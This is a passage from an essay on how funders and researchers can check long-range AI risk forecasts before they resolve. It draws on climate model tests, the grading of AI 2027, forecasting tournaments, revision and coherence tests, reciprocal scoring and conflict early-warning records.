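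The test's main limit is that it covers only fast processes. Rodwell and Palmer classed about 80% of the earlier study's parameters as fast. Oceans and ice sheets respond over years to centuries, and six hours of forecasts contain almost no information about them.

Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, studied mathematically what short forecasts can show about long-term change. They found that a model must represent its slowest patterns of variation correctly to predict the average response to a sustained forcing. Seasonal forecasts are sensitive to those patterns, so reliable seasonal forecasts could be evidence that a model has the right climate sensitivity. Unreliable ones are harder to interpret, because an error in a fast process can spoil them even if the long-term projection is correct.

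Palmer (2020), in *Short-term tests for long-term estimates*, added that such tests work only if weather forecasting and climate prediction use a unified system. The same condition applies to AI forecasting. Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's benchmark scores from a fitted trend and the chance of catastrophe from intuition. Accurate benchmark forecasts would support the trend but provide little evidence that the intuition is reliable.

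### How much of the chain a check covers

Rodwell describes a climate projection as a chain that runs from fast physics through global circulation to the oceans, ice and living things, and is only as good as its weakest link. Suppose an AI risk claim has five links, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then holds with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A short check that confirms the first link beyond doubt raises this probability to 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Confirming the first three links raises it to 0.81. But a check that shows any link is false reduces it to zero, unless the harm can occur another way. A failed check can therefore be much more informative than a passed one.

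The gain from passing is even smaller if the weakest link comes last. If the first four links each have a 90% chance of holding and the fifth has a 30% chance, the whole chain starts at about 20%, and confirming the first four can raise it only to 30%. The last link is also the least certain in the claim about automated AI research.

### Grading the first year of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its many dated numbers make it unusually easy to check early. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

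The individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach that valuation in June.

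The AI Futures Project then used the 65% figure to adjust the later dates. The scenario put about 21 months between publication and the start of a rapid takeoff in January 2027. At 65% of the pace, this takes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which moves the start to December 2027. The end of the takeoff moves from December 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the organisation put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

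Two of its choices show why a builder should set the scoring rule in advance. The 65% figure comes from averaging categories of predictions. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would put the start of the takeoff in about May 2027. The organisation reasonably preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, but this choice moves the date by seven months. The result for coding time horizons also depends on which graph is used. Measured progress was at 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

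Even perfect scoring of the first year would test only the scenario's early stages. The dangerous part begins when AI takes over AI research, and that stage had not begun in 2025. Stretching the whole timetable by one factor assumes that the later stages slip in proportion to the early ones, which nobody has tested.

The long-range estimates soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had expected, and new models had continued the trend. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need, from three years to one,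 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone would make the date about six months earlier.

This change may well have been sensible, but it revised the theory rather than confirming a prediction. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the uncertainty about which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder as a huge weakness of the method. It added two other ways to estimate the date, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. A funder of such a project could ask for two estimates at each update, one that keeps the original rule and one that includes any changes to it.

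*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade. Usefully, the grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### Does short-run accuracy identify better risk estimates?

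Funders often back people with good forecasting records, so it would help to know whether accurate short-run forecasters also make better estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

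By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that then occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
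| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

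Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple trend extrapolation. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

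The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of risk by 2100. So for now, a funder cannot use accuracy scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. But the result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk, for three reasons.

The first is noise. If all 169 people were included, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero would be roughly ±0.15. Luck in the short-run scores would also make any real correlation look weaker. If it accounted for three quarters of the variance in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15.

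The questions were also a poor match for the risks. Skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may not carry over to judging whether people will lose control of AI. And people who expect continuity score well on questions where "no change" is a good forecast, but an existential catastrophe would be an extreme break from continuity.

The results still bear on forecasters' beliefs, even without a correlation between people. Superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%. That is evidence against whatever reasoning led them to expect slow progress, and any long-range estimate that relied on the same reasoning should change too. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts, and should show whether skill lasts over the medium term.

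### What happened after 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, had asked a few long-range questions decades earlier. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with others about border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last deadlines passed in 2022, and the table gives the Brier scores.

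| Topic and horizon | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
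| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because it used the frequencies that followed. Proliferation experts still beat it clearly at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference on questions about borders, although both groups beat the baselines.

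A funder who checked the proliferation experts' forecasts after five years would have found them as accurate as a forecast that nothing would change. The five-year questions contained only one positive case, Pakistan's tests in 1998. The experts gave it an average probability of 58% and the non-experts 38%, which hints at skill, but the Brier score averaged this case with dozens of easy ones. Reporting the two average probabilities separately would have been more useful at this stage.

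Tetlock and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell faster with time on borders, where experts had no early advantage, than on proliferation. This fits the idea that an early advantage can last, but the comparison covers only two topics, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. Five of the 42 cases in the 25-year proliferation results are positive, and those five come from just three countries because Pakistan and North Korea count in both the 1988 and 1997 sets. The questions were also deliberately easy enough to give forecasters a chance, and the scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero.

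In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Proliferation experts put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No such war occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' 100-year estimates were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing who had done better over 25 years would not have changed the long-range estimate. Short-run scores for rare disasters also favour people who say the disaster is unlikely, unless it occurs. One early nuclear war would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73 (lower is better).

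### Who looks best depends on when one scores them

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no clear link between short-run and long-run views. It reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who had forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 did slightly worse on the one-year questions than those who expected this later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

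The median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly accurate. Forecasters predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

By late 2026, the ranking looked different. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd thought that a forecaster would have done well by taking the leaders' six-month predictions and allowing six to 18 months for them. He judged his own forecasts better than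 most, but he had also projected too little progress for the end of 2026.

These findings are compatible with the grading of *AI 2027*, which predicted much faster progress than most people expected. But they show how easily a funder can pick the wrong experts from a one-year score. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress, noted that the *AI 2027* team drifted toward FutureSearch's position during 2025 and that two team members moved back in early 2026. A funder who chose between the two groups at the end of 2025 might have chosen differently six months later.

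The forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together. Questions about benchmarks, revenue and coding agents all depend heavily on the overall pace of AI progress, so one fast year makes everyone who expected it look skilled. Twenty such questions may provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones.

Following the same people over time can show whether they change their long-range estimates when their short-range forecasts fail, and whether those who do become more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects repeated predictions about AI that could be used this way. The analysis has to compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, because people also leave panels. Suppose 60 of 100 experts expect some capability by 2030 and 40 expect it later. If half of the 40 drop out, the share expecting it by 2030 rises from 60% to 75%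 without anyone changing their mind.

### From one risk claim to a ladder of questions

Epoch AI suggests that people with such different long-range views could do equally well on one-year questions because they may agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI. No benchmark question can settle that dispute, so the builder needs questions whose answers would change the long-range estimate.

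Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving, but only a 20% chance of becoming a nuclear power if it does. Both therefore put the chance of a nuclear North Korea at 18%. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, so they would get the same poor Brier score of 0.67. But a question about the regime's survival, asked a few years earlier, would have distinguished them. As survival became more likely, the first forecaster should have moved toward 90% and the second toward 20%.

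A *conditional tree* writes out this reasoning. The forecaster takes a possible short-range result, states how likely it is, and estimates the long-range outcome twice, once for each answer. The estimates have to fit together:

current estimate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

where q is the chance of a yes, a is the long-range estimate after a yes, and b is the estimate after a no. The expected improvement in the long-range Brier score from learning the answer is

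q(1 − q)(a − b)²

A question, however important it sounds, is therefore valuable only if its answer is uncertain and a and b differ enough for that answer to move the estimate a long way.

In the earlier specification, OpenAI's agents completing 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks counts as a warning of runaway progress within 12 to 60 months. The forecast probability of such progress after a warning was 40%. If the warning comes just as a three-year grant begins, a *question ladder* places one question at each of several dates, each testing a different part of the causal chain. The probabilities below are illustrative.

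| Month | Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Expected error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Do agents also complete at least 70% of a fixed, secret set of two-to-four-hour research tasks? | 80% | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 12 | Has the median time from idea to finished result fallen by a third at two leading companies, according to an outside evaluator? | 50% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
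| 24 | Over the past year, has the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index risen at least 2.5 times as fast as in 2025–26? | 40% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| 36 | Over the past year, has it risen at least four times as fast? | 30% | 89% | 19% | 43% |
| 6 (rejected) | Has any model scored 90% on HLE-Diamond? | 90% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the improvement as a percentage of the forecast's current expected error, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the 12-month question, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.04, or 17% of 0.24. The percentages cannot be added together, because someone who knows the 24-month answer can already partly guess the 36-month one. After each answer, the forecaster has to revise the probabilities for the remaining questions.

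The 6-month question is whether the agents improved, rather than researchers simply giving them easier work. The 12-month question is whether research as a whole became faster, and the 24-month question is whether capabilities then advanced faster too. A yes at 36 months would mean that progress had continued to accelerate. If progress jumped once to 2.5 times the old rate and then stayed at that rate for a year, the answer would be yes at 24 months and no at 36.

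The table also shows that the questions that resolve earliest are the least valuable. The 36-month question is the most valuable, but it resolves as the grant ends, probably after the renewal decision. A funder who decides at month 30 will have three answers. If all three are no, the estimate should be at or below the 15% baseline, and the builder should have stated before the first question resolved that three noes would lower it that far.

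A sceptic should fill in the same tree as the builder. If both give the 6-month question an 80% chance of a yes, the answer cannot favour either side. But if the sceptic gives the 24-month question 15% and the builder gives it 40%, a yes favours the builder by 2.7 to 1, and a no favours the sceptic by 1.4 to 1. A limited budget is best spent on the questions where the two differ most.

Four questions can test a causal claim, but they are far too few to measure a forecaster's calibration. To measure calibration, the builder needs ladders for several claims or a new ladder each year, much as conflict forecasters issue rolling forecasts. Each ladder belongs in the frozen specification, so nobody can quietly replace a question that came out badly. The builder also has an incentive to choose questions that will come out well under almost any theory. To remedy this, Tetlock and colleagues propose,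 in research on forecasting, letting each side of a dispute nominate questions it expects the other side to get wrong.

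## Tests that need no outcome

Every check so far needs an outcome, even if it is only next year's benchmark score. But some errors in forecasts can be found without one. If a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2040, a funder can find the mistake on the day the forecasts arrive.

### What a series of revisions can show

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2031 and revises the estimate every January. If the forecaster already expects to raise it next January, the estimate should go up now. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. An efficient forecast uses all the information available at the time, so successive revisions of an efficient forecast of one fixed event should be uncorrelated:

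Cov(pₜ − pₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂) = 0

where pₜ is the forecast at time t. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive. Upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, which suggests that the forecasters took in news too slowly. People who keep bringing their AI timelines forward may be doing the same, though if up and down are equally likely, three revisions in a row will share a direction one time in four by luck.

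Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compared how far a forecast moves with how much the forecaster learns. They defined two quantities:

movement = Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

If a forecaster handles evidence correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Once the event has resolved, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the forecast's whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the first estimate. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to p′,

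movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

and this averages zero if the next forecast is, on average, equal to the current one. The formula also shows which fault the test detects. Forecasts that tend to drift back toward 50% move too much, and forecasts that tend to drift away from 50% move too little.

The equality holds for unresolved forecasts, so a funder can use it at renewal. Here is an invented set of yearly estimates for the 2031 question.

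| January | Estimate | Revision (points) | Squared movement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | – | – | 0.160 |
| 2028 | 35% | +15 | 0.0225 | 0.228 |
| 2029 | 15% | −20 | 0.0400 | 0.128 |
| 2030 | 30% | +15 | 0.0225 | 0.210 |

Total movement is 0.085, but uncertainty rose by 0.05 instead of falling. Each revision also reverses the one before it, and Nordhaus's test would detect this negative correlation. The forecaster seems to overreact to each year's news, but a perfect forecaster could have produced the same four numbers if the news was contradictory.

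### Why one forecaster's record is not enough

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement across independent forecasts is at least 3. That would take 36 records like the one in the table. For forecasts followed to resolution, the number needed depends on their starting probability. Forecasts that start at 20% have an expected movement of 0.16 each, so about 19 would be enough. Forecasts that start at 1% would require about 300. This is a serious problem for forecasting rare catastrophes.

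In simulations, they measured how often the test detects a forecaster with a known fault. Each simulated forecaster started at 50% and received up to 100 pieces of evidence. The last column shows the result for a test similar to Nordhaus's, which measures the correlation between successive revisions.

| Fault | Caught with 10 forecasts | With 30 | With 100 | Correlation test, with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
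| Gives new evidence 20% too much weight | 10% | 23% | 62% | 14% |
| Gives new evidence 15% too little weight | 13% | 25% | 63% | 14% |
| Gives earlier beliefs 5% too little weight | 9% | 25% | 70% | 24% |
| Gives earlier beliefs 20% too much weight | 38% | 76% | 100% | 87% |

A faultless forecaster fails the test about 5% of the time, so ten forecasts reveal little unless the fault is large. Economists have used much larger samples. Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*. When each event has only a few forecasts, researchers can pool them across events, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposed. Pooling helps less with AI because the forecasts tend to move together.

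A correct disaster forecast can also look sluggish when no disaster happens. Suppose the true risk is 5% a year. A correct forecast for a five-year window starts at 22.6% and, if nothing happens, falls each year to 18.5%, 14.3%, 9.8%, 5% and finally zero. Total movement is about 0.01, only 6% of the expected 0.175. The expected figure is higher because it includes the cases in which disaster strikes and the forecast jumps to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for this reason, low movement in a single forecast, however low, cannot show that the forecaster reasoned badly.

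With enough data, the test finds faults. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This tendency persisted among people who made more forecasts than average, whose excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with their excess movement in the other half. A funder could therefore learn something about a forecaster from old, unrelated questions.

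Opposite errors can still cancel out in a pooled result. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AI forecaster might update too much on each month's benchmark scores and too little on a rare decisive experiment, so routine updates are worth testing separately from responses to major news.

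Language models can supply the hundreds of forecasts that people can't. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its next update, which would mean that the update reinforces that belief instead of following the evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both that score and the movement test to AI agents.

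### Probabilities that have to fit together

A risk of h a year that is constant and independent from one year to the next builds up over T years to

1 − (1 − h)^T

A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to 63.4% over a century. A forecaster who says 1% for next year and 10% for the century therefore needs to explain the difference. The forecaster may have a good reason, such as expecting the danger to pass or being unsure how high the risk is. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% should say 1% for next year but only 43% for the century.

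In Tetlock's long-range study, experts put the risk of nuclear war at 5% over ten years and 40% over a century, which is what 5% per decade compounds to. Non-experts gave 13% and 42%, but 13% per decade compounds to 75%. The non-experts were not necessarily incoherent, because averaging people who disagree about the annual risk also pulls the century figure below the compounded one. An indicator's builder can find out which explanation is right by asking each person for yearly risk estimates and why the estimates change or stay the same.

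A probability estimate should also stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* mentions a survey in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, but had no measurement of it. Researchers could test a panel for this effect at almost no expense by asking it the same question both ways.

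*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated consistency test for language models, made up of ten checks. A program takes a question, generates logically related ones, and puts each to the model separately. It then measures the inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. A model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite is just inconsistent enough to fail.

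Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, using forecasters built on eight models and questions that had resolved by August 2024. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for four of the checks and for all ten together. A high positive number means the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
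|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at everything, but scores on a general-knowledge test predicted accuracy less well (0.55 and 0.38). The conditional check did best, perhaps because it requires a view of how events affect one another. The expected-evidence rule, which keeps the probabilities in a conditional tree consistent, was a poor guide to accuracy on this measure. With so few models, the differences between individual checks may not replicate.

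These correlations come from questions that resolved within months, so they don't show that consistency predicts accuracy years ahead. Paleka and colleagues also released 900 questions that resolve in 2028, with 3,000 consistency checks. Anyone can score models on these checks now and see in 2028 whether the more consistent models were also more accurate at long range.

Some checks may become too easy before then. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did extremely well on two simple ones. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026) found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search still broke elementary rules when it answered related questions separately. Human forecasters should probably also answer related questions separately, weeks apart, because anyone who sees them together can make the numbers match.

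Matching numbers are not necessarily better ones. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove inconsistencies, it did better on the checks they had targeted but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the GPT-5.1 forecasts:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the answers | 4.0% worse | −100% |
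| Move to the nearest consistent set of numbers | 2.8% better | −100% |
| Average ten runs | 6.6% better | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile answers and their reasoning | 9.3% better | −83% |

The most accurate repair still left some ordering violations, cases where a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. Its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% without the forecaster's written reasoning. Inconsistencies therefore seem most useful for showing where to look for mistakes in the reasoning. A builder who finds that a panel's 2030 and 2040 estimates conflict should ask for the arguments behind both before changing either.

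### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Coherence checks give forecasters no reason to work hard on a question that will resolve in 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward effort without waiting. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast f is to the other group's median m. The penalty is proportional to

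(f − m)²

Each forecaster has to guess what other skilled people will conclude after careful work, and usually the best way to do that is to do the same work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if everyone expects the others to strive for accuracy, the natural answer to coordinate on is the most accurate one. But if everyone expected everyone else to write zero, they would score just as well by writing zero. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, this outcome disappears if the other participants know that at least one person will always make the effort, and if they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

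An experiment in June 2021 compared paying forecasters for accuracy with paying them for matching a panel of superforecasters. The 1,284 participants, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. Each was randomly assigned to one of three conditions: $100 for the most accurate forecasters in their group, $100 for those who best matched the panel, or no reward for accuracy. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for accuracy pay, −0.52 for matching the panel and −0.34 for no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, accuracy pay did slightly better than pay for matching the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

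So the payment rule motivates people about as well as real scoring does, at least on questions where the evidence is easy to look up. The experiment could not show whether the panel would be right about a risk that nobody has had feedback on.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argued for using the method on existential risks, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried a version of it. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well, to test whether skill at predicting others is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others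 think, and the tournament's early results showed almost no link between participants' accuracy and their risk estimates.

The tournament's disagreements are more informative. By the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few people had changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. We can tell without waiting until 2100 that at least one of these estimates must be poor.

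The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared error. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects the other group to say 2%. The forecaster would expect a better score for writing 2%, so the method discourages people from reporting a danger that their peers have missed.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that when teams are large, one team rarely knows something the other doesn't. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an important fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This reply is fairly convincing for facts that anyone can look up, but less so for AI catastrophe, where nobody has a track record and the difficulty often lies in interpreting facts that everyone already has.

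Their second study shows that forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect U.S. deaths from COVID-19. Their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But the teams' pooled forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when the actual figure was about 379,000, and 110,000 in 2021, when about 317,000 people died in the first nine months alone. Of the 19 people who completed a survey, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

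An organiser can reduce the damage by asking each forecaster for their own estimate and a prediction of the other group's median, and paying only for the prediction. A forecaster who estimates 10% but predicts a median of 2% then loses no money by dissenting, and the organiser can use the gap to decide whom to question.

### The forecaster who never moves

A forecaster who answers 20% to the 2031 question every January passes both revision tests, because the forecast shows no movement and no change in uncertainty. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation and expected-evidence rules, among others. If the forecaster's colleagues are equally stubborn, reciprocal scoring will reward them all. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test can't detect someone who ignores evidence or someone who reasons correctly from false assumptions about the world.

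A failed test points to a fault in the forecasting process, but a pass is compatible with almost any level of risk. Two panels that put the annual risk at 1% and 0.1% can both be coherent, although their estimates for the century are 63.4% and 9.5%.

Combining the tests makes it harder for a forecaster to pass by repeating the same number. An unchanging 20% forecast for an event by a fixed date implies a risk of about 4.4% a year when five years remain and 20% a year when one remains. A funder who also asks each January for the risk over the next 12 months will see whether the forecaster believes the annual risk has risen almost fivefold or has just been copying last year's answer.

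## What conflict early warning did while it waited

A forecaster can pass every test in the previous section and still be wrong, so researchers eventually have to compare forecasts with outcomes. Those who forecast wars and mass killings can now do this for many of their forecasts. Their task is easier than warning of an AI catastrophe, because wars are fairly common and researchers can score forecasts for well over a hundred countries each year. But they too had to publish forecasts years before anyone could check them, and find funding in the meantime.

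### Significant variables, poor forecasts

Political scientists used to judge a theory of civil war mainly by whether its variables were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a relationship. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the significance of each variable in two of the most influential models of civil war with how much it helped to predict wars. They concluded that significance could be very misleading, and that the field had produced many significant results but little help in anticipating wars.

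For example, suppose war begins in 1% of country-years in countries without oil and 2% in countries with it, and the data contain 3,000 country-years of each kind. There would be 30 wars in the first group and 60 in the second, a difference that chance would produce less than twice in a thousand trials. But ranking countries by whether they had oil would give an AUC of only 0.58, and no country would be given more than a 2% chance of war in a given year.

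In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (2013), Ward, Metternich and colleagues ran a fuller test on a much-cited 2003 model that the political scientists Fearon and Laitin had not intended for forecasting. Ward's team fitted the model to data up to 1999 and used it to predict the 33 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009.

| Threshold | Wars flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
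| 50% | 2 of 33 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 of 33 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 of 33 | 256 |
| 5% | 21 of 33 | 508 |

The overall AUC was 0.65. At the 10% threshold, about one flag in 18 was right.

Part of this poor result comes from the scoring. Ward and colleagues let each country's probability build up for every year without a war. Nigeria had an annual risk of about 14.5%, so after five years its probability was

1 − (1 − 0.145)⁵ ≈ 0.54

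Both wars flagged at the 50% threshold were in Nigeria, and both depended on this accumulation. But 54% is the chance of a war at some point in the five years, not in the fifth year alone. The same method made the forecasts imply 81 wars over the decade. In 2000, before any risk had accumulated, they implied two wars, and three began. The model therefore overpredicted war less than the table suggests. It was still of little use for warning, since it gave no country an annual risk much above 15%.

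### A forecast to 2050, scored after nine years

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published the probability of conflict for every country in every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. The researchers placed each country in one of three states each year: no conflict, minor conflict or major conflict. From data for 1970–2009, they estimated how the chance of moving between states depends on population, infant mortality, education, oil, ethnic divisions and conflict in neighbouring countries. They then simulated the future one year at a time, using outside projections of population and education and carrying each simulated conflict into the next year's calculation.

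The backtest used a model fitted to 1970–2000 to predict 2007–2009, with an AUC of 0.937. A decade after the original work, *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) reported how the published forecasts had done.

| Test | Lead time | Threshold | Conflicts flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, 2007–2009 | 7–9 years | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 1–9 years | 30% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |
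| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 1–9 years | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ. The published forecasts include years soon after the data ended, which should be easier to predict than years seven to nine. The backtest concerns internal armed conflict, while Nygård and colleagues write of "wars", but the definitions probably match because they seem to include conflicts with fewer than 1,000 deaths a year. They do not specify whether 3.5% is a share of the peaceful cases or of all cases. If it is a share of all cases, the false positive rate would still be only about 4%, given conflict in about 15% of countries.

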